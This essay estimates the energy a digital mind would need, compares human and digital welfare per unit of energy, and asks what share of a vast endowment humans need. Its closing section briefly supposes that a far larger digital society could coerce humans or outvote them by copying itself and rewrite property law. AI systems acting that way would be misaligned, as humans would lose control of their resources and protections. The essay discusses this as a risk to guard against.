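A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A digital mind that needed the same power would use about 120 times less energy than the average person, who uses 79 GJ a year, but only 24 times less than a decent human life requires. Because the brain accounts for less than 1% of the average person's energy use, most of the saving would come from doing without heated rooms, vehicles and farms, and computers wouldn't have to be more efficient than brains.

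They are probably much less efficient at present. The power a digital mind needs is:

watts = operations per second / operations per joule

An operation here is one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another starts from artificial systems that already perform the function of part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses physics to calculate the most computation the brain could do with the energy it uses.

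Carlsmith finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible for matching the brain's performance. He thinks 10¹⁵ (a million billion) would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. In a later lecture, *Video and transcript of talk on AI welfare*, he calls the subject "really messy" but still uses 10¹⁵.

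More recent figures haven't converged:

- Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ for the whole brain and suggests 10¹⁴ for the parts that matter to having a mind, since much of the brain manages the body and people born with only one hemisphere can function normally.
- Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10¹⁶, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷.
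- *More than MACs* (2025) counts signals crossing synapses and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion per joule, which at 20 watts is roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ per second.
- *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the brain at 10¹⁸.

The hardware figures are firmer. Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip, draws about 1,000 watts and can in theory perform 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Real workloads fall well short of this because chips wait for data and need cooling, so Sharma assumes 10¹² operations per joule. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI, puts the limit for conventional chips at around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16-bit precision, and at 5 × 10¹⁵ with cruder 4-bit numbers. Combining the brain estimates with two of these efficiencies gives:

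| Operations per second | Watts at today's efficiency | GJ per year at today's efficiency | Watts at the 16-bit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 32 | 3 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 320 | 33 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100,000 | 3,200 | 330 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 3,300 |

At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a digital mind would now use 32 GJ a year, which is 60% of the final energy the average person uses and twice what a decent human life could require with the best technology. Its advantage over the average person is therefore a factor of 1.7 rather than 120. At Sharma's estimate of 10¹⁶, humans get much more welfare per unit of energy. The world's primary energy use would run about two billion such minds, a quarter of the number of people it supports now.

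This could change quickly. Shiller reports that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations per second could run on 21 watts in 11 to 12 years, after a 48-fold improvement. Reaching 4 watts would take about 16 years and bring chips close to the estimated efficiency limit for 16-bit arithmetic. A mind that needs 10¹⁶ operations per second could reach 21 watts only with lower-precision arithmetic or a different kind of hardware.

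Better software could matter more than better chips, because a digital mind need not work like a brain. Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, needs 1.4 × 10¹² operations to process 100 tokens (words or parts of words), by Shiller's rule of two operations per parameter for each token. Processing 100 tokens a second at today's efficiency would take 1.4 watts for this model and about 80 watts for the much larger Llama 3 405B. (Shiller's table gives a figure ten times as high for the larger model, apparently by mistake.) If a digital mind the size of Llama 2 7B could have as much welfare as a person, digital minds would already exceed the ratio of 120.

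Nobody knows how much welfare a digital mind could have per unit of energy, or whether it could have any. Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to match the brain's abilities. Welfare might take much less, or it might require something that computation alone doesn't provide.

The comparison also slightly favours digital minds, because the human figures include the energy used to build homes and vehicles, while the digital figures leave out the energy used to make chips and data centres. Digital minds might also want detailed virtual surroundings, which would take more computation. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to support, beyond the falling price of hardware. The figures above suggest that Shulman and Bostrom are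 probably right about the long run, but that today's technology is far from achieving their ratio of 120 unless welfare takes much less computation than a brain performs.

### Whether digital minds have welfare

Researchers disagree about whether present AI systems have welfare. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that "language agents", programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories, and that leading theories of wellbeing then imply that some existing systems can fare well or badly. Shiller thinks current systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who believes conscious AI is far away and may be impossible, but that it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility.

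Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience, a 20% chance that one would by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. The median chance given that a system without experience could have welfare was 10%, so most respondents would probably reject the argument that desires are enough for welfare. These estimates are probably higher than those of experts in general, because people who take digital minds seriously were more likely to take part.

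The comparison can account for uncertainty about whether digital minds have welfare at all. Suppose they would produce 120 times as much welfare per GJ as humans if they had any. A 10% chance that they do would make their expected welfare per GJ 12 times that of humans, and a 1% chance would make it about equal. But if the ratio is 1.7, as with today's hardware, a 10% chance puts humans well ahead. Welfare per GJ on today's hardware therefore gives little reason to favour digital minds, even for someone who takes their welfare seriously.

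Digital minds could also have negative welfare. A fifth of the experts expected them to have more bad experiences than good ones, for instance because developers neglect their welfare or because training is unpleasant. A mind that can produce a lot of welfare per unit of energy might be able to produce just as much suffering.

### Whether there is a common scale

The calculations so far treat a year of digital life as worth the same as a year of human life. This assumption is most plausible for a faithful simulation of a human brain, if such a simulation is conscious at all. For a mind built differently, a year might contain a hundredth of the welfare of a human year, or a hundred times as much. If it contained a hundredth, the ratio would fall from 120 to 1.2.

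Mathers doubts that any mind could have more intense pleasures than humans do. He is attracted to the view that every conscious mind has the same maximum intensity of pleasure and of pain, which would rule out the hedonic range route. A reader of his post raised a difficulty. Suppose Ann's worst pain is 20 times as intense as her best pleasure, and Ben's is 40 times as intense as his. If their best pleasures are equally intense, Ben's worst pain is twice as intense as Ann's, so they can't have the same maximum for both pleasure and pain. Mathers replied that this probably defeats the simple version of his proposal.

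An intermediate view, set out in *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons*, seems more promising. On this view, two identical brains in the same state must have the same welfare, and comparisons become vaguer as minds become less alike, until no comparison may be possible. Engineers might extend the range of comparable minds by copying a human brain and changing it in small steps, each of which clearly makes its experiences more or less intense. This could show that one mind's pleasure is greater than another's, but perhaps not by how much, which is necessary for calculating an energy ratio.

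Fischer and Sebo (2024) argue in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* that comparing the welfare of humans and AI systems is difficult but may be tractable. Recent work has begun to measure AI systems, but not on a scale shared with humans. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their choices and generally found robust correlations. This suggests that some models have fairly stable preferences. It doesn't show whether satisfying those preferences is worth anything, or how much it is worth compared with satisfying a person's.

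Shiller scores possible future systems from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, such as stable goals and the ability to learn, then adds the scores and squares the total. A system with a total of 10 counts about twice as much as one with a total of 7. On this measure, simulated people living in virtual worlds score 0.87 out of 1 and robot labourers score 0.22. But these are outward traits that make a system look as if it matters morally, and squaring the total is a judgment about how they combine. The score is useful for roughly forecasting which systems people will worry about, but much less useful for deciding who should get a given amount of energy.

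### Many small beneficiaries

Mathers also objects that reproductive capacity doesn't belong on the list of routes to becoming a super-beneficiary, because Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a single being. A billion digital minds could have more total welfare than humanity even if each was less efficient than a person. If they also used more energy in total, they would be no more efficient as a group either.

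He is right about the definition, and copying doesn't change the average in the first table. This matters little to someone who wants to maximise total welfare, because to them a thousand minds with one unit each are as good as one mind with a thousand. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. But many people think it matters how welfare is divided. Someone who would give a spare GJ to whoever has the strongest individual claim would have no reason to favour a digital mind merely because it has a billion copies.

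Experts seem to expect digital welfare to come mostly from large numbers of minds rather than from a few with enormous capacity. The median respondent in the Caviola and Saad survey thought that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Yet the median respondent expected only 7.5% of digital welfare to come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity ten years after the first digital mind. Both questions assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Some respondents doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, since a larger mind might make finer distinctions without feeling anything more strongly.

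### Whether digital minds would saturate too

A digital mind might stop benefiting from more resources, just as a person does. Designers could remove boredom, but Mathers suggests that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and be unable to function. Hedonists could accept that as a good life, but it would be a poor life under an objective list theory that values a balance of goods, because a mind that never tires of one good has little reason to pursue the others.

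Even if each digital mind's welfare levelled off as it used more energy, total welfare would not, since anyone with spare energy could start another mind. The marginal GJ would then produce about as much welfare as the average GJ. The same is true of humans, so the usual comparison between a digital mind and a rich person is somewhat unfair. Energy that could run new digital minds could instead support new people, who would each need perhaps 15 to 40 GJ a year rather than the hundreds that some rich people use. However, new people take decades to grow up, and someone has to want to raise them.

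Only people who think that creating happy beings is good in itself have a reason to spend energy on copies or babies. For someone who cares only about beings that already exist, running faster is the most important of the nine routes, because it lets an existing digital mind benefit from far more energy than a human would have time to use.

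## How large an ample human share would be

In an economy that included digital minds, the energy humans need could be a small share of the total. That share depends on how well people live and how large the total becomes.

### The energy budget for ten billion people

United Nations demographers projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Humanity's share of an energy supply is:

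share = people × energy per person / total energy

The table applies this to ten billion people at three standards of living. The decent living figure is final energy and the other two are primary energy. At today's ratio of primary to final energy, delivering the 5 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) in the first row would take about 7 TW of primary energy.

| Standard | GJ per person | Ten billion people | Compared with world use now | Part of the sunlight reaching Earth | Part of the Sun's output |
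|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living, best technology (final) | 15.3 | 5 TW | 36% of final energy | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 80 trillion |
| World average, 2018 (primary) | 79 | 25 TW | 1.3 times primary energy | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 16 trillion |
| United States, 2018 (primary) | 284 | 90 TW | 4.7 times primary energy | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4 trillion |

The world now uses about 19 TW of primary energy. About 170,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions, more than two billion times what reaches Earth.

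At the middle standard, people would need more than today's entire energy supply, but only a seven-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth and less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. An ample human share would therefore be small only if the total energy supply grew enormously. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 300 years and the Sun's output in about 1,000.

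The budget leaves out the sunlight that grows crops and keeps the oceans from freezing. Anyone who surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for this light to reach Earth. Counting all 170,000 TW of it raises the human share to about one part in 2.4 billion of the Sun's output. That is still tiny, but it is nearly 7,000 times the 25 TW in the table, so a guarantee of 25 TW alone would omit most of the energy that keeps people alive.

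The American figure, by contrast, is higher than an American way of life requires, because engines and power stations waste much of the energy. *How Much Power Do We Need* (Frierson, 2026) estimates that North Americans would need more than four times the 485 watts per person of a decent life if they ran everything on electricity. This suggests a little over 2,000 watts each, or somewhat more than 20 TW for ten billion people.

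Frierson also calculates that solar panels on 0.1% of Earth's surface, an area about the size of Spain, could supply enough energy for everyone to live decently. This is a cautious estimate. Sunlight at ground level averages about 180 watts per square metre, so panels with 20% efficiency covering that area would produce around 18 TW. The poorest billion people could have a decent life on less than 0.5 TW, under 4% of the final energy the world uses now.

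### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth sheds extra heat by warming up until it radiates more into space, so there is a limit to how much energy people can safely use at its surface, even if the supply is unlimited. A rough formula is:

warming in °C = 0.77 × energy use in TW / 510

Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so dividing terawatts by 510 gives watts per square metre. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, which works out to 0.77 °C for each watt per square metre.

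| Energy use | Watts per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 19 TW (now) | 0.04 | 0.03 °C |
| 25 TW | 0.05 | 0.04 °C |
| 90 TW | 0.18 | 0.14 °C |
| 660 TW | 1.3 | 1 °C |
| 1,700 TW (1% of Earth's sunlight) | 3.3 | 2.6 °C |

Waste heat wouldn't stop ten billion people from each using as much energy as the average American, but it would constrain a much larger economy that ran on nuclear fusion or power beamed from space. At 3% growth a year, energy use would reach 660 TW in about 120 years.

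Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem, because the sunlight they collect would have heated the ground anyway, but they need land. Covering a tenth of all land with panels would yield about 540 TW. A plausible upper limit for energy use on Earth is therefore several hundred terawatts, not 170,000. The middle standard would take about 4% of 660 TW, and the American standard 14%. The share could fall to a seven-thousandth only if most of the economy moved into space, where computers can radiate their heat away without warming the Earth.

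### Materials and land

On Earth, materials and land run short sooner than energy does. The table scales the decent living estimates of Vélez-Henao and colleagues up to ten billion people:

| Per year | Efficient scenario | 2015 technology | World use in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials (billion tonnes) | 33 | 48 | 91 |
| Farmland in use (million square km) | 27 | 30 | About 48 |
| Water (billion cubic metres) | 2,000 | 2,080 | 3,900 |

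Even in the efficient scenario, decent living would thus take more than half of the farmland the world uses now, mostly to grow food. The solar panels needed to supply 5 TW would cover about 135,000 square kilometres, or 0.5% as much land.

Land was the tighter constraint long before modern agriculture. Foragers used only about 5 GJ each, but Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite an estimate that their way of life could support less than 1% of today's population. Vélez-Henao and colleagues find that 65 countries currently use less land than decent living would require, while only 29 use less material. The land requirement varies widely with diet and farming. If ten billion people each needed as much land as people in Iceland do, they would need 80 million square kilometres, over half the land on Earth.

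Materials become scarce at higher standards of living. The average American uses about 30 tonnes of materials a year, so ten billion people living that way would use 300 billion tonnes, more than three times what the world extracted in 2015. The International Resource Panel, a United Nations body, has suggested 6 to 8 tonnes per person a year as a sustainable target for 2050. Decent living would fit within that target in most countries, but the world average of about 12 tonnes exceeds it.

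In the Stanford University press release, Rob Jackson warns that raising everyone's energy use to the American level could be catastrophic for the environment, even with renewable energy, because of the land and materials required. The concern about materials is stronger than the one about land. Solar panels producing 90 TW would cover about 2.5 million square kilometres, or 1.7% of the world's land, although solar farms also need space between the panels.

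Beyond Earth, materials are as abundant as energy. Countries that come close to decent living for all have 177 tonnes of buildings, machines and infrastructure per person. At that level, ten billion people would need 1.8 trillion tonnes, less than a millionth of the mass of the asteroid belt. People can also recycle most metals, but they can't reuse energy once it has become low-grade heat. Land is harder to replace, because space habitats can add room but can't reproduce particular places, such as the Mediterranean coast.

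### The present scale of computing

Computers still use far less energy than people use for everything else. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This was 17% more than in 2024, and consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Data centres used about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of electricity the world consumed in 2025 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, 2026).

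The world's data centres use an average of 0.055 TW, or about 7 watts for each person alive. The same energy could provide decent living for about 114 million people. If a mind needed 1,000 watts, as Carlsmith's brain estimate implies at today's efficiency, the data centres could run about 55 million minds, provided they did nothing else.

*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, double the current level. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) attributes this figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. Earlier in the year, the IEA had projected 950 TWh, which would be about 3% of the world's electricity.

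AI's energy efficiency has improved even faster than demand has grown. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, and people are using AI much more.

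The agency also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%. If so, an ample human share would remain a large part of the economy for at least another decade. But the estimate adds up productivity gains task by task, so it is a poor guide to an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, including building more machines.

### What could make a fixed share too small

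Suppose humanity had a permanent right to 25 TW. Ten billion people would have 2,500 watts each. If the population then grew by 1% a year for 200 years, there would be 73 billion people with about 340 watts each, less than a decent life requires. Current forecasts point to a shrinking population after the 2080s, but much longer lives could reverse the decline.

Rising prices could cause trouble much sooner. If humans received a seven-thousandth of all income, and everyone, human or digital, spent the same fraction of income on renting land, humans could rent only a seven-thousandth of the world's land, or about 2 square metres each. They could have as much energy as the average person has now, but less than a thousandth of the farmland they need.

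This example probably exaggerates the danger, because digital minds might have little use for farmland and could do most of their computing in space. If rents did rise, people who own the land they live on would get richer, but renters could lose their homes. The same would apply to other things whose supply can't be increased, such as positional goods.

Electricity markets already provide a small example of competition between computing and households. The IEA warns that data centres can raise prices where supply is tight, because companies can build them faster than utilities can build power plants and grids. Where there is spare capacity, the extra demand can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more customers. Competition from computing therefore hurts households mainly when supply can't keep up with demand. This applies to land because its supply can't grow.

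Inequality among humans would also raise the average they need. In South Africa, where the Gini coefficient of energy use is 0.75, Vélez-Henao and colleagues calculate that getting the poorest tenth to decent living without reducing inequality would take seven times the minimum. Applied to the whole world, that would be 107 GJ per person, or 34 TW of final energy for ten billion people, which is still only a five-thousandth of Earth's sunlight. But no average can guarantee that everyone has enough, because there is no limit to how unequal a society can be.

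New goods could raise the requirement far more than inequality like South Africa's would. If each of ten billion people ran 100 AI servers at 10 kilowatts each, the servers would use 10,000 TW. This is 400 times the middle standard and 15 times the energy use that would warm the planet by 1 °C, so most of the servers would have to be in space. Yet 10,000 TW is only one part in 40 billion of the Sun's output. People whose share was fixed at a number of terawatts that seemed ample in 2026 could therefore miss out on goods that a very rich civilisation could easily provide.

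### Floors and percentages

Humanity could instead have a right to a percentage of the total. The table compares a floor of 25 TW with a guarantee of 1%, again for ten billion people:

| Total energy | 25 TW as a share of the total | Watts per person from 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 19 TW (now) | More than all of it | 19 |
| 660 TW | 3.8% | 660 |
| 170,000 TW | 0.015% | 170,000 |
| 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 0.000000000006% | 400 trillion |

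At today's total, a 1% share would give each person less power than their food does. It wouldn't provide the middle standard of 2,500 watts per person until the total reached 2,500 TW. A floor protects people while the total is small or if it later shrinks, for example after a war, but only if the total is still large enough to cover the floor. Today's total is too small to cover a floor of 25 TW.

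A percentage protects humans from being left behind if the economy grows a thousandfold, because they can afford new goods and keep bidding for land against everyone else. A fixed floor would leave them with the same energy, but their share of total income would keep falling, and with it their ability to compete for scarce things. Guaranteeing whichever is larger, the floor or the percentage, would protect against both dangers.

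Neither kind of guarantee prevents inequality among humans unless it applies to each person. In the IEA's older Sustainable Development Scenario, for instance, everyone gets electricity and clean cooking, which Millward-Hopkins and colleagues describe as a floor on consumption. But the scenario doesn't limit what the richest use, which is a main reason its total energy use in 2050 is more than twice the researchers' own estimate of the minimum needed.

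The unit of a guarantee also matters. Inflation can erode a minimum set in money, and a minimum set in joules is little use to someone who can't afford land. A minimum defined as a list of goods, such as a home, food and medical care, avoids both problems, but someone has to keep the list up to date. A guaranteed percentage needs no list, but it requires an honest measure of the total, and those who control the rest would have a reason to understate that total.

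The total needed to meet a floor for each person also grows with the population. If people had many more children, a per-person floor would leave less for whoever owned the rest of the economy, while a fixed percentage for humanity as a whole would be divided among more people.

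## What a small share of a vast endowment is worth

A guaranteed percentage could be tiny and still make every human immensely rich, provided the total grew large enough. Shulman and Bostrom use this to argue that humans and digital minds could share resources without either losing much, supposing that digital minds can have welfare at all. They compare three policies:

| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get |
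|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 100% | 0% |
| All to super-beneficiaries | 0% | 100% |
| The split | 0.01% | 99.99% |

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" considers a split that gives 0.01% of resources to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from resources than humans do. To a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be "90+% as desirable" as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the economy astronomically rich. The paper concludes that it seems attractive to make both extremes less likely in exchange for a better chance of the split.

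The utilitarian half of the claim follows from simple arithmetic if welfare grows in proportion to resources and humans do nothing terrible with their share. If each unit of resources held by humans did a thousand times as much harm as a unit put to its best use does good, the split would be only 90% as good as putting everything to its best use. The human half depends on how quickly extra resources lose value for people who are already extremely rich.

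### The value of 0.01% to humans

Suppose human wellbeing is logarithmic, with zero at the neutral level:

wellbeing = log(resources / neutral level)

With logarithms to base 10, every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit. If the whole endowment is 10ᵏ times what would keep everyone at the neutral level, owning all of it is worth k units. A 0.01% share is 10,000 times smaller, which costs four units, so as a fraction of the whole it is worth:

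(k − 4) / k

The table compares this function with two others. The bounded function is 1 − (neutral level / resources), which cannot exceed 1 and has the same shape that Hall and Jones used in their main case. The linear function is (resources / neutral level) − 1.

| k | Logarithmic | Bounded | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 50% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
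| 13 | 69% | Almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 80% | Almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 90% | Almost 100% | 0.01% |

If a year of life on 10 GJ is neutral, ten billion people need 3.2 TW to reach the neutral level, and the Sun's output is about 10¹⁴ times that. If the neutral level is today's average energy use, the Sun's output is about 10¹³ times what they need. Across this range, the split is therefore about 70% as valuable as the Sun's whole output, if value grows with the logarithm of energy.

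A larger endowment raises the worth of the split only slowly. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by the research group Forethought, puts the number of stars that humanity could ever affect at 10²². If they all shone like the Sun, k would be 35 or 36 and the split would be worth 89%. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is thus slightly too high for logarithmic utility even with all those stars, too low for the bounded function, and far off for the linear one.

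Because the split gives humans a fixed percentage, they would be poor in a small economy. Ten billion people would each get today's average of 2,500 watts only once the total passed 250,000 TW, which is more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Where zero lies

Saying that one outcome is 69% as good as another makes sense only once the zero point is fixed. Temperature has the same problem, since 20 °C looks like twice 10 °C, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. With k = 13, the whole endowment is worth 13 units and the split is worth 9. If zero were set ten units lower, with no change in anyone's life, they would be worth 23 and 19, and the split would be 83% as good instead of 69%.

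Suppose humans can either take 0.01% of the endowment for certain or gamble on getting all of it, and end up at the neutral level of wellbeing if they lose. If they judge gambles by average wellbeing, a 69% chance of winning is exactly as good as the certain 0.01%. If the chance is smaller, they should take the 0.01%.

Forethought defines the value of a future in the same way, except that its losing outcome is extinction. The two zero points coincide only for someone who thinks extinction is equal in value to everyone living at the neutral level. Many people would consider extinction much worse, which makes the sure share more attractive. The split would be worth 90% at k = 13 only if losing were 27 units below neutral, about twice the distance that owning everything is above neutral.

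### How fast extra resources lose their value

Economists describe how quickly returns diminish with the *elasticity of marginal utility*, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. It is 0 for the linear function, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for the bounded function above. For any elasticity η other than 1, the general formula is:

wellbeing = [1 − (neutral level / resources)^(η − 1)] / (η − 1)

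The value of the split changes very quickly around an elasticity of 1. At k = 13, the formula gives:

| Elasticity | Value of a 0.01% share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 1.1 | 92% |
| 1.24 | 99.4% |
| 2 | Almost 100% |

Most estimates are above 1. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) estimated the elasticity from how reported happiness rises with income in six surveys, which covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. They also found some evidence that the top steps of the happiness scale stand for larger gains than the lower ones, and correcting for this gave 1.24 for the combined data.

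Reviews that pool several methods tend to give higher values, around 1.5 or 1.6. A recent proposal for American policy, written by the economist Daniel Acland for the research organisation Equitable Growth (2025), implies 1.4. Under it, a dollar would count five times as much as usual for a household on about $14,000 and a fifth as much for one on about $140,000. A dollar therefore counts a twenty-fifth as much when income is ten times higher.

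If an elasticity of 1.24 held at every level of wealth, the split would be worth far more than 90%. But Acland adds that academics know little about the marginal utility of income outside this range, which spans one factor of ten. The country averages that Stevenson and Wolfers used span 2.4 factors of ten, from about $250 to $64,000 per person, while the calculation for the Sun's output covers thirteen.

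Small errors in the elasticity matter a great deal over such a large range. When income rises tenfold, an extra dollar becomes 7.9 times less valuable with an elasticity of 0.9 and 12.6 times less valuable with 1.1. A survey could easily fail to distinguish these two elasticities, yet the split is worth 37% at 0.9 and 92% at 1.1.

Both extrapolations also give odd results. With an elasticity of 1.24, no amount of wealth could lift a life more than 6.5 times as far above neutral as the first doubling does. A logarithm has no ceiling, but going from today's average to a ten-billionth of the Sun's output takes 44 doublings. At roughly 0.3 points of life satisfaction each, they would add 13 points to a 0-to-10 scale, so either the curve flattens somewhere or the scale stops measuring further gains in wellbeing.

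Hammitt (2026) objects that every way of estimating marginal utility needs strong assumptions, because there is no objective method for comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. The split depends on how one group would rank its own possible futures, which doesn't require such a comparison. But the estimates come mostly from comparing rich people with poor people, so the objection applies to them.

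### Why both sides can gain from a division

Suppose humans and super-beneficiaries each have a 50% chance of ending up with everything, and the loser is left at zero. The table gives the average value of this contest to each side, along with two possible agreements, for k = 13:

| | Contest | Humans get 0.01% | Humans get 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with logarithmic utility | 50% | 69% | 92% |
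| Humans with linear utility | 50% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Super-beneficiaries with linear utility | 50% | 99.99% | 90% |

Humans with logarithmic utility gain from either agreement because it guarantees them a small first part of the endowment, which holds most of the value for them. The super-beneficiaries gain because they get far more than half on average. If both sides had linear utility, any share above 50% for one side would leave the other worse off than in the contest, so the only gain from an agreement would be avoiding the losses from fighting.

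The 10% agreement is better supported than the original split. It gives humans with logarithmic utility over 90% of what they want whenever k is above 10, and it gives total utilitarians 90%. Bostrom and Shulman themselves later suggested, tentatively, that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%, and share it widely. They think there is a stronger case for a much smaller guarantee of at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, which is about ten million stars by Forethought's count.

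Differences in which resources people want create further gains. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a scenario in which a majority with ordinary moral views keeps the Milky Way and a utilitarian minority takes every other galaxy it can reach. The utilitarians give up almost nothing, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A 0.01% share, by comparison, would be two million galaxies. Some groups may also care more than others about having resources soon or avoiding risk, and can trade with groups that care less.

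Two groups can sometimes satisfy their aims with the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. But Forethought expects this to be rare among groups with linear aims, since each will probably want resources arranged in one particular way. Two groups that want different gods worshipped have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

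In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill writes that this kind of compromise is the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible, but that it is far from guaranteed to succeed. He guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10% of its potential value.

### Aims that grow with resources

Some people want things that scale with resources, such as a life extended without limit, as many happy descendants as possible, or more monuments than a rival. Forethought gives the example of someone who collects galaxies for their own sake. To such a person, 0.01% of everything is worth only 0.01% as much as all of it.

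Ordinary people may be more like this than surveys suggest. Suppose someone's wellbeing follows the logarithm plus a tiny linear part that adds one unit at a million times the neutral level. At 100 times the neutral level, the logarithm gives two units and the linear part gives 0.0001, which no survey could detect. At 10¹³ times the neutral level, the logarithm gives 13 units and the linear part gives ten million. The split is then worth 0.01% to this person, although their wellbeing would have looked purely logarithmic at every income studied.

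Forethought also argues that as people get richer, they put more of their resources into whatever has the slowest diminishing returns. Billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, which weakens optimists' hope that the extra resources will go to altruism. Some people have linear aims, meaning that they value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Forethought guesses, very roughly, that altruists would be ten times as common among them as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, then 1% of people with linear aims would be altruists and 99% would want something else.

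This makes the timing of an agreement important. Most people today care far more about safety, health and a comfortable life than about distant galaxies, so they might readily give up their claim to the galaxies in exchange for those things. Once everyone is safe and rich, only the galaxies are left to bargain over, and what people will accept depends on the part of their wants that is linear in resources. Both sides can therefore gain more from an early agreement, but it binds people before they know what they will want.

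In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session from 2026, Moorhouse describes a view on which the future is great as long as one's own "neck of the woods" goes well and nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. Its holders could get nearly everything they want through trade. Moorhouse thinks such views are less tenable than they appear, though not hopeless. One reader objects that, on Forethought's own analysis, compromise will probably miss the best future, and that society would do better to pursue improvements that are easier to reach and keep. Moorhouse also warns against treating a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren, since it could still be far better than today's world. Likewise, under the split, even a person with purely linear aims would be vastly better off with 0.01% of the Sun's output than anyone is now.

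### Keeping a small share

If a group has 0.01% of all resources, everyone else combined has 9,999 times as much. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to resources in space could quickly grow far larger than one without that access. The larger society might not attack early, but once it was overwhelmingly stronger, it could easily coerce the smaller one.

Fast digital societies could also go through centuries of politics in a human lifetime. Suppose property changes hands by force once every 200 years, and digital minds live through 1,000 years for each calendar year. Property would then change hands by force 400 times in 80 calendar years. If humans had a 99% chance of keeping their share each time, they would have less than a 2% chance of keeping it through all 400.

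A small share that is secure can therefore be better than a larger one that might be lost. With logarithmic utility and k = 13, a 10% share is worth 12 units and a 0.01% share is worth 9, so someone who is sure to keep the smaller share should prefer it if their chance of keeping the larger one is below 75%.

Voting wouldn't protect humans if digital minds could copy themselves freely, because the copies could outvote humans and rewrite property law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with those copies. They also propose creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the arrangement, including when these minds design their successors.

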